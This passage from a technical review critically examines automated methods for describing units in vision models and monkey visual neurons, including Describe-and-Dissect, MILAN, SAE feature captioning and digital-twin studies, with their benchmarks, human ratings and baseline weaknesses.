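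Two of the failures that Bai and colleagues analyse fit this explanation. Unit 515 in the third block seems to respond to animal ears. Its label leaves out the ears and adds that the animals are resting, presumably because captions often mention what animals are doing but rarely mention their ears. Unit 1880 in the fourth block seems to respond to line patterns, but the lines belong to plants and other natural things, and the label doesn't mention the lines.

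Captions also omit how strongly each image activates the unit and, when they describe whole images, which part of the image activates it. So GPT-3.5 Turbo gives a caption of the strongest exemplar the same weight as a caption of one of the weakest. Pipelines that include activation values in the prompt try to address this.

The summarizer can also lose information. Its output is limited to five words, so it reduces a list of unrelated things to something generic. For example, it gave the label "patterned items" to unit 193 in the third block, which Bai and colleagues consider uninterpretable or polysemantic. For such units, they offer a variant that returns several of the five candidate labels and drops those too similar to a better one. The summarizer can also focus on one element, as it did for unit 106, where the common property was less obvious.

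The generated images can't restore these lost details. If none of the candidate descriptions mentions ears, Stable Diffusion gets no prompt to draw them, and the selection step can only pick a wrong description.

### Class names as correct answers

Bai and colleagues repeated Oikarinen and Weng's class-name test on all 1,000 output units of the ResNet50 and compared their method with MILAN.

| Measure of similarity to the class name | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
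|---|---|---|
| CLIP | .708 | .760 |
| mpnet | .279 | .459 |
| BERTScore | .821 | .829 |

The mpnet score shows a clear improvement. The BERTScores are not very informative because they are on the raw scale, where even unrelated sentences score this high.

Bai and colleagues leave CLIP-Dissect out of this comparison because its word list can contain the class names, which they consider an unfair advantage. But in Oikarinen and Weng's test of the same units, CLIP-Dissect scored .790 on CLIP and .526 on mpnet using a list of common English words, higher than Describe-and-Dissect on both. Free-text descriptions offer no advantage for units that detect ordinary object classes, and a word list that includes most of the right nouns helps considerably.

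### The Mechanical Turk study

Hidden units have no correct description to compare against, so Bai and colleagues had people evaluate the descriptions. They randomly chose 200 units from each of four layers of the ResNet50 and 50 from each of four layers of a ResNet18 trained on Places365, for a total of 1,000 units. Three workers assessed each unit. The design closely follows Oikarinen and Weng's earlier study of CLIP-Dissect.

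Each worker saw a unit's top ten images and four descriptions, one per method. They rated how accurately each description fit most of the images, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and then picked the best description. Of the 3,000 responses, 2,187 passed a check that the ratings were consistent with the choice.

| | Network Dissection | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect |
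|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, mean rating | 3.14 | 3.21 | 3.67 | 4.15 |
| ResNet50, chosen as best | 12.7% | 13.3% | 23.1% | 50.9% |
| ResNet18, mean rating | 3.33 | 3.14 | 3.52 | 4.14 |
| ResNet18, chosen as best | 12.6% | 13.3% | 19.4% | 54.7% |

Bai and colleagues conclude that workers chose Describe-and-Dissect's descriptions more than twice as often as those of the best other method. The averages support this, with factors of 2.2 and 2.8. The first version of the paper, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024), *Describe-and-Dissect*, also includes results by layer. The factor was largest in the third block of the ResNet18, at 58.1% against 15.2%, and just under two in the last block of both networks. Describe-and-Dissect's mean rating was about half a point higher than CLIP-Dissect's. The votes make the difference look larger than the ratings do, because a method whose descriptions are slightly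 better on most units can win most of the votes.

Bai and colleagues evaluated their own method in this comparison. They seem to have tested the baseline fairly, since CLIP-Dissect's ratings of 3.67 and 3.52 are close to the 3.57 that Oikarinen and Weng had measured. The choice of images is a bigger concern. Workers saw the top images that Describe-and-Dissect had computed, apparently including its crops, so they judged its descriptions against much the same images that BLIP had captioned. The other methods had ranked or marked their images differently. Bai and colleagues justify the choice on the grounds that their probe dataset includes the earlier methods' probe datasets, but they also advise taking the results "with a grain of salt".

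Like other ratings of top images, these measure only recall, so a broad phrase like "colorful nature scenes" can get a high rating without predicting much about the unit.

### The same method judged on all images

Three of the five people who wrote Describe-and-Dissect later worked on Oikarinen and colleagues' rating study, which covers images at all activation levels. Workers saw a description with 15 images at a time and marked the images that contained the concept. The score is the correlation between these judgements and the unit's activations.

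Because two error-prone workers judged each image, the result also depends on a prior, the probability assigned to a concept being present before anyone looks at the image. Oikarinen and colleagues either set the prior to 1% for every image or estimated it with SigLIP. They tested 100 units in the last block of the ResNet50 and 100 in the last layer of a vision transformer. The last column is the single-concept version of the weighted sums that Oikarinen and Weng had proposed.

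| Model | Prior | CLIP-Dissect | Describe-and-Dissect | Single best concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 1% | .150 | .158 | .178 |
| ResNet50 | SigLIP | .182 | .166 | .211 |
| Vision transformer | 1% | .123 | .067 | .151 |
| Vision transformer | SigLIP | .186 | .090 | .238 |

CLIP-Dissect averages .160 over the four rows, and Describe-and-Dissect averages .120. On the ResNet50, the two methods score about the same, with differences close to the standard errors of .010 to .013, so Describe-and-Dissect no longer has the half-point lead it had in the earlier ratings of the same layer of the same model. On the transformer, Describe-and-Dissect is clearly worse.

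Oikarinen and colleagues suggest two reasons. Descriptions based only on top images tend to be too specific to cover weaker activations, and pipelines that use language models are less consistent, so they describe some units poorly. The test also put Describe-and-Dissect at a disadvantage, because Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 Turbo with a small open model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to save money. The transformer units had only one value per image, so there was no active region to crop. The test also covered only late layers of ImageNet models, where a single noun is often enough to describe a unit.

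The change in ranking is still strong evidence about what the Mechanical Turk ratings measured. A worker who looks at ten pictures rewards a phrase that captures what is distinctive about them, but that phrase may not fit many of the images that activate the unit less strongly. Ji and colleagues, a separate group, found a similar order with generated images, with Describe-and-Dissect between MILAN and CLIP-Dissect.

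### Removing or replacing one part at a time

Bai and colleagues tested each part of the pipeline, though not all of the tests produced numbers.

Bai and colleagues argue that cropping is critical because a captioner describes whatever is in the picture. This is plausible, but the evidence consists of selected examples. For unit 475 in the third block, shown on the *Describe-and-Dissect* project page, candidates written without crops included irrelevant things, which cropping removed. A few favourable examples don't show how often crops help or how often they hide context that matters.

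**Captioner.** Replacing BLIP with CLIP, which assigned each image one of 20,000 words, hardly changed the scores on output units (.758 instead of .760 on CLIP similarity, .447 instead of .459 on mpnet). In hidden layers, Bai and colleagues found single words too limiting, but they support this only with examples. They also tried BLIP-2, a newer captioner. The final descriptions had a CLIP similarity of .87 to those written with BLIP, which they take as a sign that the choice of captioner matters little. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because even the constant label "depictions" had a similarity of .79 to the human annotations in their test on MILANNOTATIONS. BLIP-2 also missed some simple visual properties in early layers that BLIP had mentioned, so a newer captioner isn't necessarily better.

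Bai and colleagues also replaced both the captioner and the summarizer with GPT-4o, which can take images as input. The descriptions were similar in many examples, and the original pipeline seemed better where BLIP had written the better captions. If summarizing captions instead of images lost a lot of information, GPT-4o should have done clearly better. However, the comparison has no scores, and they don't make clear whether GPT-4o saw the exemplars together or captioned them one by one.

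Without GPT-3.5 Turbo to summarize them, the individual captions become the candidate labels. One unit's top images share the colour orange, but its label became "pile of oranges", which describes only the fourth image and misses the common colour. The selection step didn't reject this label because Stable Diffusion draws very orange pictures from it. Some raw captions also repeat words nonsensically, a problem that the first pass of GPT-3.5 Turbo normally fixes.

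Describe-and-Dissect's comparison of language models is poor evidence that a stronger summarizer helps. On 26 output units, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 had mpnet scores of .451 and .473, while GPT-3.5 Turbo had .140. But GPT-3.5 Turbo had averaged .459 on all 1,000 output units, so either these 26 units were unusually hard for it or something went wrong in that run. Oikarinen and colleagues later cited the comparison to justify using Llama 3.1.

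**Selection.** Bai and colleagues compared the full pipeline with simply taking the first candidate, on 50 units per layer with two ratings each.

| | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 3.54 | 3.77 | 4.00 | 4.02 | 3.84 |
| Full pipeline | 3.54 | 4.00 | 4.24 | 4.13 | 3.97 |

Selection adds .13 points on average and nothing in the first block, perhaps because the candidates for simple units differ little. Most of the quality therefore comes from the captions and the summary, so users can save computation by skipping selection, which requires 50 generated images per unit. The full pipeline takes about 39 seconds per unit on one graphics processor, or 22 hours for the 2,048 units in the last block of a ResNet50.

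### Satellite images and 850 "fishing" units

Bai and colleagues also applied the method to models that classify land cover from aerial and satellite images. In one model, they deleted the units whose descriptions resembled no other unit's, assuming that these units were uninterpretable. They did not retrain the classifier, and its accuracy fell from 71.6% to between 49.5% and 70.5%, depending on the layer. Deleting the same share of units at random lowered accuracy by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points more than deleting the selected units. The descriptions therefore contain some information about which units matter, although units with odd descriptions may just be less active.

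The other model was a ResNet50 trained on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images with ten land-cover classes. Its probe dataset combined EuroSAT with ImageNet and Broden. In the last block, 41.65% of the units, or about 850, had descriptions related to fishing. Deleting them all did not change the accuracy on any class, so Bai and colleagues conclude that these units are irrelevant to the task.

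A land-cover model is unlikely to have 850 units for fishing. A simpler explanation would be that most of them are never active. If a unit's activation is zero on every image, its ranking of the images is arbitrary and may just follow the order of the files, in which case all such units would get the same "top" images and similar captions. Bai and colleagues don't report the activations, so this is a guess, but checking whether each unit is ever active before captioning its images would show if it is right.

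Deleting the units described as pink or purple, another 30% of the layer, reduced accuracy from 95.3% to 24.3%. Bai and colleagues attribute this drop to a spurious correlation between these colours and classes such as forest. However, if the "fishing" units are inactive, the pink and purple units make up about half of the layer's active units, and deleting that many could ruin the classifier whatever they detect.

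### The case against MILAN and a reply

Bai and colleagues criticize MILAN for depending on a fairly small training set. They say this makes it brittle and that it often performs poorly outside its training data. They also find its labels too generic and limited to simple visual properties.

The best evidence for the last point comes from a test without human raters. For each class taken from other datasets, Bai and colleagues found the unit in the last block of the ResNet50 whose description was closest to the class name, then measured how well the unit's activation separated that class from the rest. The table gives the AUROC.

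| Classes from | MILAN | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | .591 | .704 |
| CIFAR-100 | .651 | .740 |
| Places365 | .650 | .709 |

Both methods described the same units, so Describe-and-Dissect's labels are evidently more useful for finding a unit that responds to a given thing. When several units shared the closest description, the score is the average over those units, which lowers the score of a method that gives many units the same vague label. That seems fair, since someone searching the labels couldn't tell those units apart either.

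The claim that MILAN is brittle is less well supported. The rating study used classifiers trained on ImageNet and Places365, the same datasets as the classifiers in MILANNOTATIONS, so MILAN's low ratings in that study don't show how it performs further from its training data. Similarity to human annotations doesn't settle the comparison either. On 103 ResNet152 units whose annotators had roughly agreed, Describe-and-Dissect scored .777 and MILAN .770 on CLIP similarity, but MILAN led on mpnet similarity, .139 to .109. Oikarinen and colleagues reject such comparisons in principle, because they are valid only if each unit has a single correct description.

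The choice of images probably also lowered MILAN's ratings in the Mechanical Turk study. Its training data came from images ranked by maximum activation, but the workers saw images ranked by mean activation, and Bai and colleagues concede that the maximum would probably have suited MILAN better. The images also didn't highlight the active areas, so a description like "the area on top of the line" made little sense to workers.

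MILAN also has an advantage in early layers, because its captioner receives the visual features of all the active regions together, without relying on individual image captions to mention a pattern. For one unit in the second block of the ResNet50, probed with the small images of CIFAR-100, MILAN produced "Spots of the color white", CLIP-Dissect chose "dots", and Network Dissection chose "dotted", while Describe-and-Dissect produced "blue-themed designs".

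## Captioning weakly activating images as well as strong ones

The language model in Describe-and-Dissect receives only captions of a unit's top images, so it has no evidence of what the unit doesn't respond to. Two studies from 2026 add captions of things that activate the unit weakly. Chiaburu and colleagues caption the less active parts of a dictionary feature's top images. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) uses models that predict the responses of neurons in monkeys' brains, and captions the images with the lowest predicted responses out of 1.2 million.

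### Eighty captions, each with a number

Chiaburu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on patch embeddings from three image encoders: DINOv2, SigLIP and a standard vision transformer (ViT). The images came from CUB-200-2011 (photographs of birds), a 100-class subset of ImageNet, and Caltech 101 (photographs of objects). Each SAE had 12,288 features. For each combination of SAE, encoder and dataset, the researchers described the 200 features with the highest average activation among those that were active often enough.

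The captioner, LLaVA 1.5, separately describes each cell of a 4-by-4 grid laid over an image. The feature's activation in each cell is converted to a whole number from 0 to 10, where 10 is the feature's maximum. Five of the feature's top ten images therefore give 80 captions, each paired with a number. A model from Gemma, Google's family of open language models, reads the list and writes one sentence describing the visual concept that causes high activation.

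The low numbers help to separate things that appear in the same photograph. Suppose a feature responds to cartons and a photograph shows a cat and a carton. A cell that shows only the cat should get a low number, from which Gemma can infer that the cat is not the cause. A cell that shows both doesn't help. All 80 cells also come from images that activate the feature strongly, so Gemma never gets a description of a cat on a sofa with no carton in the photograph.

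### Stock phrases in a printed prompt

The paper prints part of the prompt for feature 4762, which comes from an SAE trained on DINOv2's embeddings of the bird photographs. The excerpt shows five of the 80 captions.

| What the caption describes | Activation |
|---|---|
| A green, grassy field | 5 |
| A blue sky with white clouds | 6 |
| A bird's wing | 3 |
| A bird's feathers | 3 |
| A curled green leaf | 6 |

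All five captions begin with "The image features a close-up of", and all five mention texture and shape. The grass has "a variety of shapes and textures", the clouds add texture and take on various shapes, and the leaf has a textured surface and a unique shape. Several also include praise, such as "visually appealing" or "visually striking". This wording comes at least partly from the instruction to LLaVA: "Directly describe the texture, shapes, and colors visible in this close-up image."

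A phrase that accompanies activations of 3 and 6 alike carries no information about the feature. Gemma nevertheless described the feature as responding to green vegetation and singled out "the textures, veins, and shapes" of the plants. A reader could conclude that the feature responds to the outline of a leaf, but the captions mention shape no matter what they describe. Gemma's own instructions also list shape, texture and colour as examples of concepts, so the captions may not be the only source of these words.

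The clearest case is another feature, which Gemma described as responding to tree branches, "particularly when they are shown in close-up". LLaVA had been told that every cell was a close-up, so this qualification probably comes from the captioning procedure rather than the feature.

Even with the activation values, Gemma may also not take every caption into account. The prompt defines values above 5 as strong activation, so the sky at 6 counts as strong and the grass at 5 does not. Yet the description includes grass and omits sky. On these five captions alone, "background without the bird" would fit better than "green vegetation". The other 75 captions may have favoured vegetation, and a patch of water used later to test the description had an activation of only 2, which is evidence against "background". Still, someone who reads only the description wouldn't know that a patch of sky had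 one of the higher activations.

### Predicting activations from captions

To score a description, Chiaburu and colleagues adapted a method from *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023), which used GPT-4 to explain neurons in a language model. A simulator, a language model whose only information about the unit is the description, predicts the unit's activation on new inputs. In the vision version, the simulator is again Gemma. It predicts a number from 0 to 10 for each of 160 captions, 80 from the five top images that the explainer was not given and 80 from five random images.

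The score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions p and the true activations t:

r = Σ(p − p̄)(t − t̄) / √[Σ(p − p̄)² · Σ(t − t̄)²]

Here p̄ and t̄ are the averages over all 160 cells. The paper calls this the autointerpretability score. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship.

For feature 4762, the paper prints 11 of the 160 pairs of true and predicted values. The first six true values are 5, 5, 4, 5, 5 and 5, and the simulator predicted 9, 8, 4, 9, 9 and 5. The last five are 1, 2, 1, 2 and 2, and it predicted 0 for all of them. These predictions are off by about two points on average, but their correlation with the true values is .94, because correlation is unaffected by differences in scale. The correlation over all 160 pairs is .76.

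In these pairs, most of the variation is between the beginning and the end of the list, which are different photographs if the cells are listed image by image. A simulator can then score well by recognizing which photographs contain vegetation, even if it is poor at locating the active cells within them. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes a related weakness in language models. If a feature responds to the word "stop" only in some contexts, a broad description can lead the simulator to mark every "stop" and still reach a high correlation. In the vision version, such broad descriptions lower the score somewhat more because the top images also contain less active cells.

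### Scores between .02 and .43

The table gives the average score for each combination. The three kinds of SAE differ in how many features are active on a patch. About half are active in the vanilla version, 20% in TopK, which keeps only the largest activations, and 0.8% in MP, which picks 100 features one after another.

| Encoder | Images | Vanilla | TopK | MP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Birds | .35 | .16 | .35 |
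| DINOv2 | ImageNet subset | .28 | .08 | .43 |
| DINOv2 | Caltech 101 | .20 | .06 | .38 |
| ViT | Birds | .16 | .02 | .28 |
| ViT | ImageNet subset | .21 | .05 | .42 |
| ViT | Caltech 101 | .15 | .05 | .38 |
| SigLIP | Birds | .35 | .15 | .28 |
| SigLIP | ImageNet subset | .35 | .06 | .32 |
| SigLIP | Caltech 101 | .25 | .08 | .28 |

Even the best average, .43, means that the predictions account for less than a fifth of the variance for a typical feature. Some TopK features tended to be less active where their descriptions predicted more activity. For TopK features of the ViT on the ImageNet subset, 56.7% of the correlations were statistically significant, but the median was .05. With 160 cells, a correlation has to be about .16 to be significant. Because the median is below that, at most half of the correlations can be significantly positive, so at least 6.7% must be significantly negative.

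The feature, the captions, the explainer or the simulator can cause a low score, and Chiaburu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate these causes. They tested different sizes of Gemma on 100 vanilla features of DINOv2 for the bird photographs. The score rose from .20 with 2 billion parameters to .35 with 12 billion, but was only .33 with 26 billion, so a larger language model would probably not have helped much.

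Shuffling the captions among the cells as a control lowered the score from .35 to −.01, so the captions carry information about where a feature is active. But the control shuffles the captions of strong and weak cells together, so it doesn't show what the weak cells contribute.

They also compared dictionary features with the encoder's own units. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) found dictionary features much more interpretable than neurons in language models. In DINOv2's final layer, the vanilla SAE's features scored .35 and the original units .28. In an early layer both scored .30, but 181 of the original units dropped out of the average because their predicted and true activations were zero in every cell. If they started with 200 units, as elsewhere, the original units' average covers only 19.

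In a user study, 16 participants did the same tasks for two MP features, one for branches and one for water. Instead of captions, they saw the photographs with the activations printed on them, on a scale reduced to three levels. Gemma scored .66 and .88 on this scale, and the participants averaged .51 and .63. Gemma's scores on individual images correlated with the participants' at .62, which Chiaburu and colleagues take as support for the procedure. But the 95% confidence interval runs from .13 to .87 because there were only 14 images. Branches and water are also easy to name, so the study doesn't show how well captions work for a feature that responds to something like a particular curve.

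### Neurons that images can suppress

Lad and colleagues wanted to describe neurons in two areas of the macaque brain: V1, the first area of the cortex to process visual input, and V4, a later area that responds to more complex shapes and textures. They used recordings and models from *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* (Karantzas, Franke and colleagues, 2026). Monkeys looked at 7,500 to 15,000 different images per session while probes recorded how often individual neurons fired. A vision network called a digital twin then learned to predict these responses, with a separate output for each neuron. Each output is a single number per image, so researchers can describe it like any other unit, although it has no activation map.

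Low activation means something different for a monkey's neuron than for a dictionary feature. Karantzas and colleagues found that many neurons fire at a raised rate even when the monkey sees a plain grey screen. Some images increase this rate and others reduce it, so the lowest-ranked images may have something in common. When a dictionary feature is zero on most images, thousands of them tie for last place, and any choice of fifteen is arbitrary.

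Lad and colleagues therefore described suppression only for neurons whose responses were spread fairly evenly around the middle. They required a skewness, a measure of how lopsided a distribution is, below 2. This left 166 of 205 neurons in V4 and 343 of 438 in V1. They also adjusted all images to the same overall contrast within the neuron's receptive field, the part of the visual field to which it responds. Otherwise, the images that activated a neuron least might just have been those with the lowest contrast. Karantzas and colleagues caution that this adjustment doesn't remove every effect of contrast.

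The procedure has four steps:

1. The digital twin predicts each neuron's response to 1.2 million ImageNet images, and the 15 highest and 15 lowest form two exemplar sets.
2. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a vision-language model from Google, writes a dense caption of each image, with exact colours, materials, proportions and positions.
3. Gemini reads the captions, without the images, and writes one paragraph about what drives the neuron and another about what suppresses it.
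4. Gemini turns each paragraph into 15 prompts, the image generator Imagen 4.0 draws them, and the digital twin predicts the neuron's response to the pictures.

The captioning instruction is to give enough detail to recreate the image from the text alone. To check the captions, Lad and colleagues used Imagen to generate images from them and found that the new images resembled their originals more than they resembled random images. This is a weak test, since a caption reading only "a German shepherd" would probably pass it too.

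They used captions because vision-language models are poor at comparing many images at once, especially when the images share something like an orientation. They cite published benchmarks for this but don't test it on their own neurons. *BrainExplore* (2025), a study of human brain scans, also used captions, but only for strongly activating images. Its vision-language models often gave wrong or overly general answers when they had to find what several images shared.

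Dense captions don't prevent the prompt from influencing the description. The printed instructions for the third step include a sample answer about a dark object "against a light, desaturated background". The paper's example of what a description might contain also includes dark rounded objects "against light, desaturated backgrounds". Some V4 neurons may actually prefer this contrast, but Lad and colleagues didn't test how sensitive the descriptions are to the prompt's wording.

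### How often the generated images worked

Lad and colleagues compared each response with the neuron's predicted responses to the 1.2 million photographs. An image above the 95th percentile activates the neuron more than 95% of those photographs do. The descriptions often failed to specify position, size and angle, so the researchers rotated every generated image by any angle, shifted it by up to 1.5% of its width or height, and scaled it by a factor between 0.9 and 1.1. They kept the version with the highest predicted response, or the lowest when testing suppression. As a baseline, they ran the same search on random photographs.

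| Area and type of description | Threshold | Neurons, generated images | Neurons, random images |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, driving | above 95th | 96.1% | 8.8% |
| V4, driving | above 99th | 84.4% | 0.0% |
| V4, suppressing | below 5th | 97.6% | 13.3% |
| V4, suppressing | below 1st | 78.9% | 0.0% |
| V1, driving | above 95th | 96.1% | 8.1% |
| V1, driving | above 99th | 80.6% | 0.7% |
| V1, suppressing | below 5th | 56.6% | 23.5% |
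| V1, suppressing | below 1st | 47.8% | 4.0% |

In V4, descriptions of what suppresses a neuron work about as well as descriptions of what drives it. This suggests that for most of these neurons, the least activating images share something that a paragraph can describe.

It is less clear how large the advantage over random images is. According to the paper, a neuron counts as a success if its best generated image passes the threshold. The best of 15 independent random photographs would pass the 95th percentile for 54% of neurons (1 − 0.95¹⁵), even without rotation or scaling. The reported baseline is only 8.8%, so either the random images were scored by a different rule or the figures in both columns are medians over images, which another part of the paper reports. If the comparison is between the best generated image and a typical random one, it exaggerates the effect of the descriptions.

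Random photographs also differ from Imagen's pictures in ways unrelated to the neuron, such as how prominent the main object is. Images generated from the descriptions of other neurons would have been a stricter baseline.

The search over rotations matters most in V1, whose neurons are sharply tuned to orientation. Lad and colleagues included every angle because the image generator can't reliably produce the one a neuron prefers. A description that mentions parallel stripes can therefore succeed without naming their angle. So the 96.1% for V1 reflects both the description and the search, and the preferred orientation may have come from the search.

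### Why suppression in V1 was harder to describe

Suppressing descriptions failed for about 43% of the V1 neurons tested, and most of the failures were not near misses. Responses to the images fell within the lowest 1% for 47.8% of neurons, but for 40.5% they didn't reach even the lowest 10%.

Lad and colleagues offer two explanations, which they call speculative. One is that a neuron can be suppressed in many ways. For example, thin vertical lines might drive a neuron while horizontal lines, thick lines and dense textures all suppress it. A single paragraph about what such images share could be too vague to generate any of them. But Lad and colleagues report that these neurons' lowest-activating images looked about as coherent as their highest-activating ones, which doesn't fit this explanation very well.

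The other explanation is that ordinary language, or the models that read and draw from it, lack precise terms for orientation and spatial frequency (how closely stripes are spaced). This is plausible for V1 in general, but it doesn't explain why only the suppression descriptions did worse. As Lad and colleagues note, an imprecise picture should be more likely to miss the narrow range of images that drive a neuron than the broad range that suppress it. The driving descriptions should therefore have done worse, but they reached 96.1%.

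A separate analysis, which covers only the strongly activating images, suggests where V1 descriptions lose detail. For every pair of neurons, Lad and colleagues measured how similar their responses were and how similar the texts about them were, then correlated the two measures. In V1, the correlation was .51 for the dense captions and .23 for the finished descriptions. In V4, it was .36 for both. So in V1, much of the information about how neurons differ seems to be present in the captions but lost when Gemini summarizes them. Part of the drop may occur because the caption figure averages over several texts per neuron, while the description is a single text.

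### Tests on a model of the neuron

No monkey saw the generated images. The digital twin selected the exemplars and also scored the pictures made from their descriptions, so any error in the twin affects both steps. Lad and colleagues kept only neurons for which the twin's predictions correlated with the averaged recordings at more than .4. This excluded nearly half of the 394 neurons recorded in V4. A correlation of .4 corresponds to 16% of the variance, so the twin of a neuron near the cut-off may respond to rather different things than the neuron does.

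The V4 twin is also built on a ResNet50 pretrained to classify images, and the exemplars come from ImageNet. Things common in ImageNet are easy for Gemini to describe, for Imagen to draw and for the ResNet50 to represent, which may partly explain the high success rates. Lad and colleagues point out that random ImageNet photographs have the same advantages and do much worse, but they accept that the results may not hold for other kinds of images. They call animal experiments an essential next step and note that similar twins' predictions have held up in such experiments before.

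This limitation matters less for describing vision models, because the twin is itself a vision model and the tests measure its responses directly. Only the inference from the twin to the monkey's neuron is uncertain.

### What the low end adds

Chiaburu and colleagues' pipeline includes weakly activating cells to narrow a single description. For example, a low activation beside the caption of a bird's wing is a reason to leave wings out of a description of vegetation. The pipeline never describes the low end separately, which makes sense for a feature whose lowest possible activation is zero.

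Lad and colleagues use the weakly activating images to write a second description, of what suppresses the neuron. They test the two descriptions separately, and "dark round shapes drive this neuron" could be right even if "fine grass suppresses it" is wrong. It is unclear whether the weakly activating images also sharpen the description of what drives the neuron. According to the methods section, Gemini identifies what distinguishes the two sets of captions, but according to a figure caption, it summarizes each set separately. The one prompt printed for this step mentions only strongly activating images. If Gemini summarized the sets separately, the captions of weakly activating images did not influence the description of what drives the neuron.

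Neither paper includes an ablation that measures what the captions of weakly activating images contribute. For the dictionary features, one could give Gemma only the captions of highly active cells and leave the simulator unchanged. For the monkey neurons, one could write the driving description with and without the captions of weakly activating images. The existing test might not reveal a difference, though, because it only checks whether images that fit the description activate the neuron. A description that is too narrow would pass, and one that is somewhat too broad might also pass if its best images happened to be the kind that activates the neuron.

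*From Activation to Intervention* comes closest to such an ablation, but with images instead of captions. GPT-5.6-Terra saw examples for a dictionary feature and had to pick which of two similar test images activated the feature more, so chance accuracy was 50%. The table gives GPT-5.6-Terra's accuracy for features of DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2.

| Test images | Top examples only | Top and low-activating examples |
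|---|---|---|
| Birds (NABirds) | 66.3% | 73.0% |
| Birds (CUB) | 64.3% | 70.3% |
| Cars | 67.4% | 73.2% |
| ImageNet | 74.7% | 76.9% |

Low-activating examples helped on every dataset, and more on birds and cars, where the images are much alike, than on ImageNet. For SigLIP 2 features, the gains were 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points. But GPT-5.6-Terra compared the test images with the examples directly and didn't have to put the difference into words. Written descriptions based on top examples were 59.0% to 74.1% accurate across all settings, which was lower than the accuracy with the examples themselves. The experiment didn't include written descriptions based on both top- and low-activating examples, so it doesn't show how much of the gain would remain with written descriptions.

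## LLaVA features described by a larger LLaVA model

A vision-language model (VLM) can take the exemplars themselves as input, so it doesn't need captions. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2024) took this approach in *Large Multi-modal Models Can Interpret Features in Large Multi-modal Models*, using two models from LLaVA, a family of open VLMs. The subject model, LLaVA-NeXT, has 8 billion parameters, and the explainer has 72 billion.

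LLaVA models turn an image into a sequence of vectors and pass these to a language model, which processes them together with the words of the user's question. The units in this study come from the language model, not the image encoder. Zhang and colleagues trained an SAE on the output of the 25th of the language model's 32 layers, using about 779,000 samples from LLaVA-NeXT's fine-tuning data. The SAE has 131,072 features, of which at most 256 are active at any position. Doubling the number of features did not lower the training loss. Since the layer processes words as well as image patches, a feature can respond to both.

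### Five pictures, mostly black

The procedure for one feature has four steps:

1. LLaVA-NeXT processes 46,684 images, some from its training data and some from other datasets. The pipeline records the feature's activation at the 576 positions of each image, a grid of 24 by 24.
2. It averages the 576 values and keeps the five images with the highest mean.
3. In these five images, the most active patches stay visible and everything else turns black.
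4. The 72-billion-parameter model receives the masked images and describes what the visible regions have in common.

Ranking by the mean again favours large regions. If a feature responds to both a wide stretch of road and a small road sign, its five images will probably show roads.

The prompt refers to "a series of images", so the explainer apparently gets five separate pictures instead of one grid. It must consider only the highlighted regions, describe their common features briefly and avoid interpretation. The prompt's two examples of good answers are "mesh-like structures" and "actions related to joy or happiness". The second seems to conflict with the ban on interpretation, since joy has to be inferred from faces and gestures. It may also encourage descriptions that mention emotions. Zhang and colleagues present a "happy" feature as one of their main findings, but they don't test whether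 changing the prompt's examples changes the descriptions.

If the explainer finds no common pattern, or only a few scattered spots are visible, it should answer that it can't produce a description. MILAN and Describe-and-Dissect lack this useful option. Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the explainer declined.

### From train tracks to an IoU

In the paper's scoring example, a feature's description begins "The feature activates on the train tracks". The small language model Llama 3.1 8B shortens this to "Train tracks". Grounding DINO, a detector that finds objects matching a phrase, then locates tracks in each of the five images, and the segmentation model SAM outlines them. Each image's score is the IoU of the outlined region and the feature's active region.

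Suppose the tracks in the first photograph cover 60 of the 576 positions, the feature is active on 40, and 30 are in both regions. The IoU is 30 / (60 + 40 − 30), or .43. If the other images score .35, .20, .12 and 0, the feature's score is the average, .22. The 0 could be because the feature was active on something else, or because the detector missed the tracks.

A correct description can also get a low score, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. A feature that responds only where the rails meet the sleepers covers a small part of the tracks, so its IoU is low even though "train tracks" is close to the truth.

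The shortening step can remove important information. One worked example in its prompt shortens a description of a neuron that responds to "Honda vehicles or the Honda logo" to "Honda vehicles". If the neuron responds to the logo, the pipeline would compare a small badge with the outline of an entire car.

### 5,000 features against random images

Zhang and colleagues scored 5,000 features, about 4% of the dictionary. Besides the IoU, they computed a CLIP score (multiplied by 100 here) between each description and the feature's top five images. For both measures, the baseline replaces these images with five random ones. A language model sorted the descriptions into six types, and two experts judged whether each of 60 descriptions, ten per type, fitted the active regions.

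| Type of description | IoU | CLIP score | CLIP score, random images | Accepted by experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | .20 | 24.4 | 18.1 | 70% |
| Object | .19 | 24.0 | 18.2 | 85% |
| Part | .21 | 23.5 | 18.1 | 60% |
| Material | .39 | 24.1 | 18.1 | 95% |
| Texture | .21 | 20.9 | 18.4 | 80% |
| Colour | .10 | 20.3 | 19.6 | 60% |
| All | .20 | 23.6 | 18.2 | 75% |

The IoU on random images was only .005 overall, 40 times lower than on the top images. This difference is much less impressive than it looks, because at most 256 of 131,072 features are active at a position, so an average feature is active on about one of the 576 positions of a random image. A region that small has an IoU close to zero with almost any other region, regardless of the description. A better baseline would keep the top images and swap the descriptions between features. Zhang and colleagues don't report this baseline,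 and they don't compare their method with MILAN, Describe-and-Dissect or any other system.

The scores also come from the same five images that the explainer described, so they test only how well the description fits those images. The experts' judgements have the same limit, but they are still the most informative column because a quarter of them were negative even on images the explainer had just been shown. GPT-4o accepted 89% of 600 descriptions in the same kind of task. It may be more lenient than the experts, or it may make some of the same mistakes as the explainer. The differences between types in the last column are unreliable because there are only ten descriptions per type.

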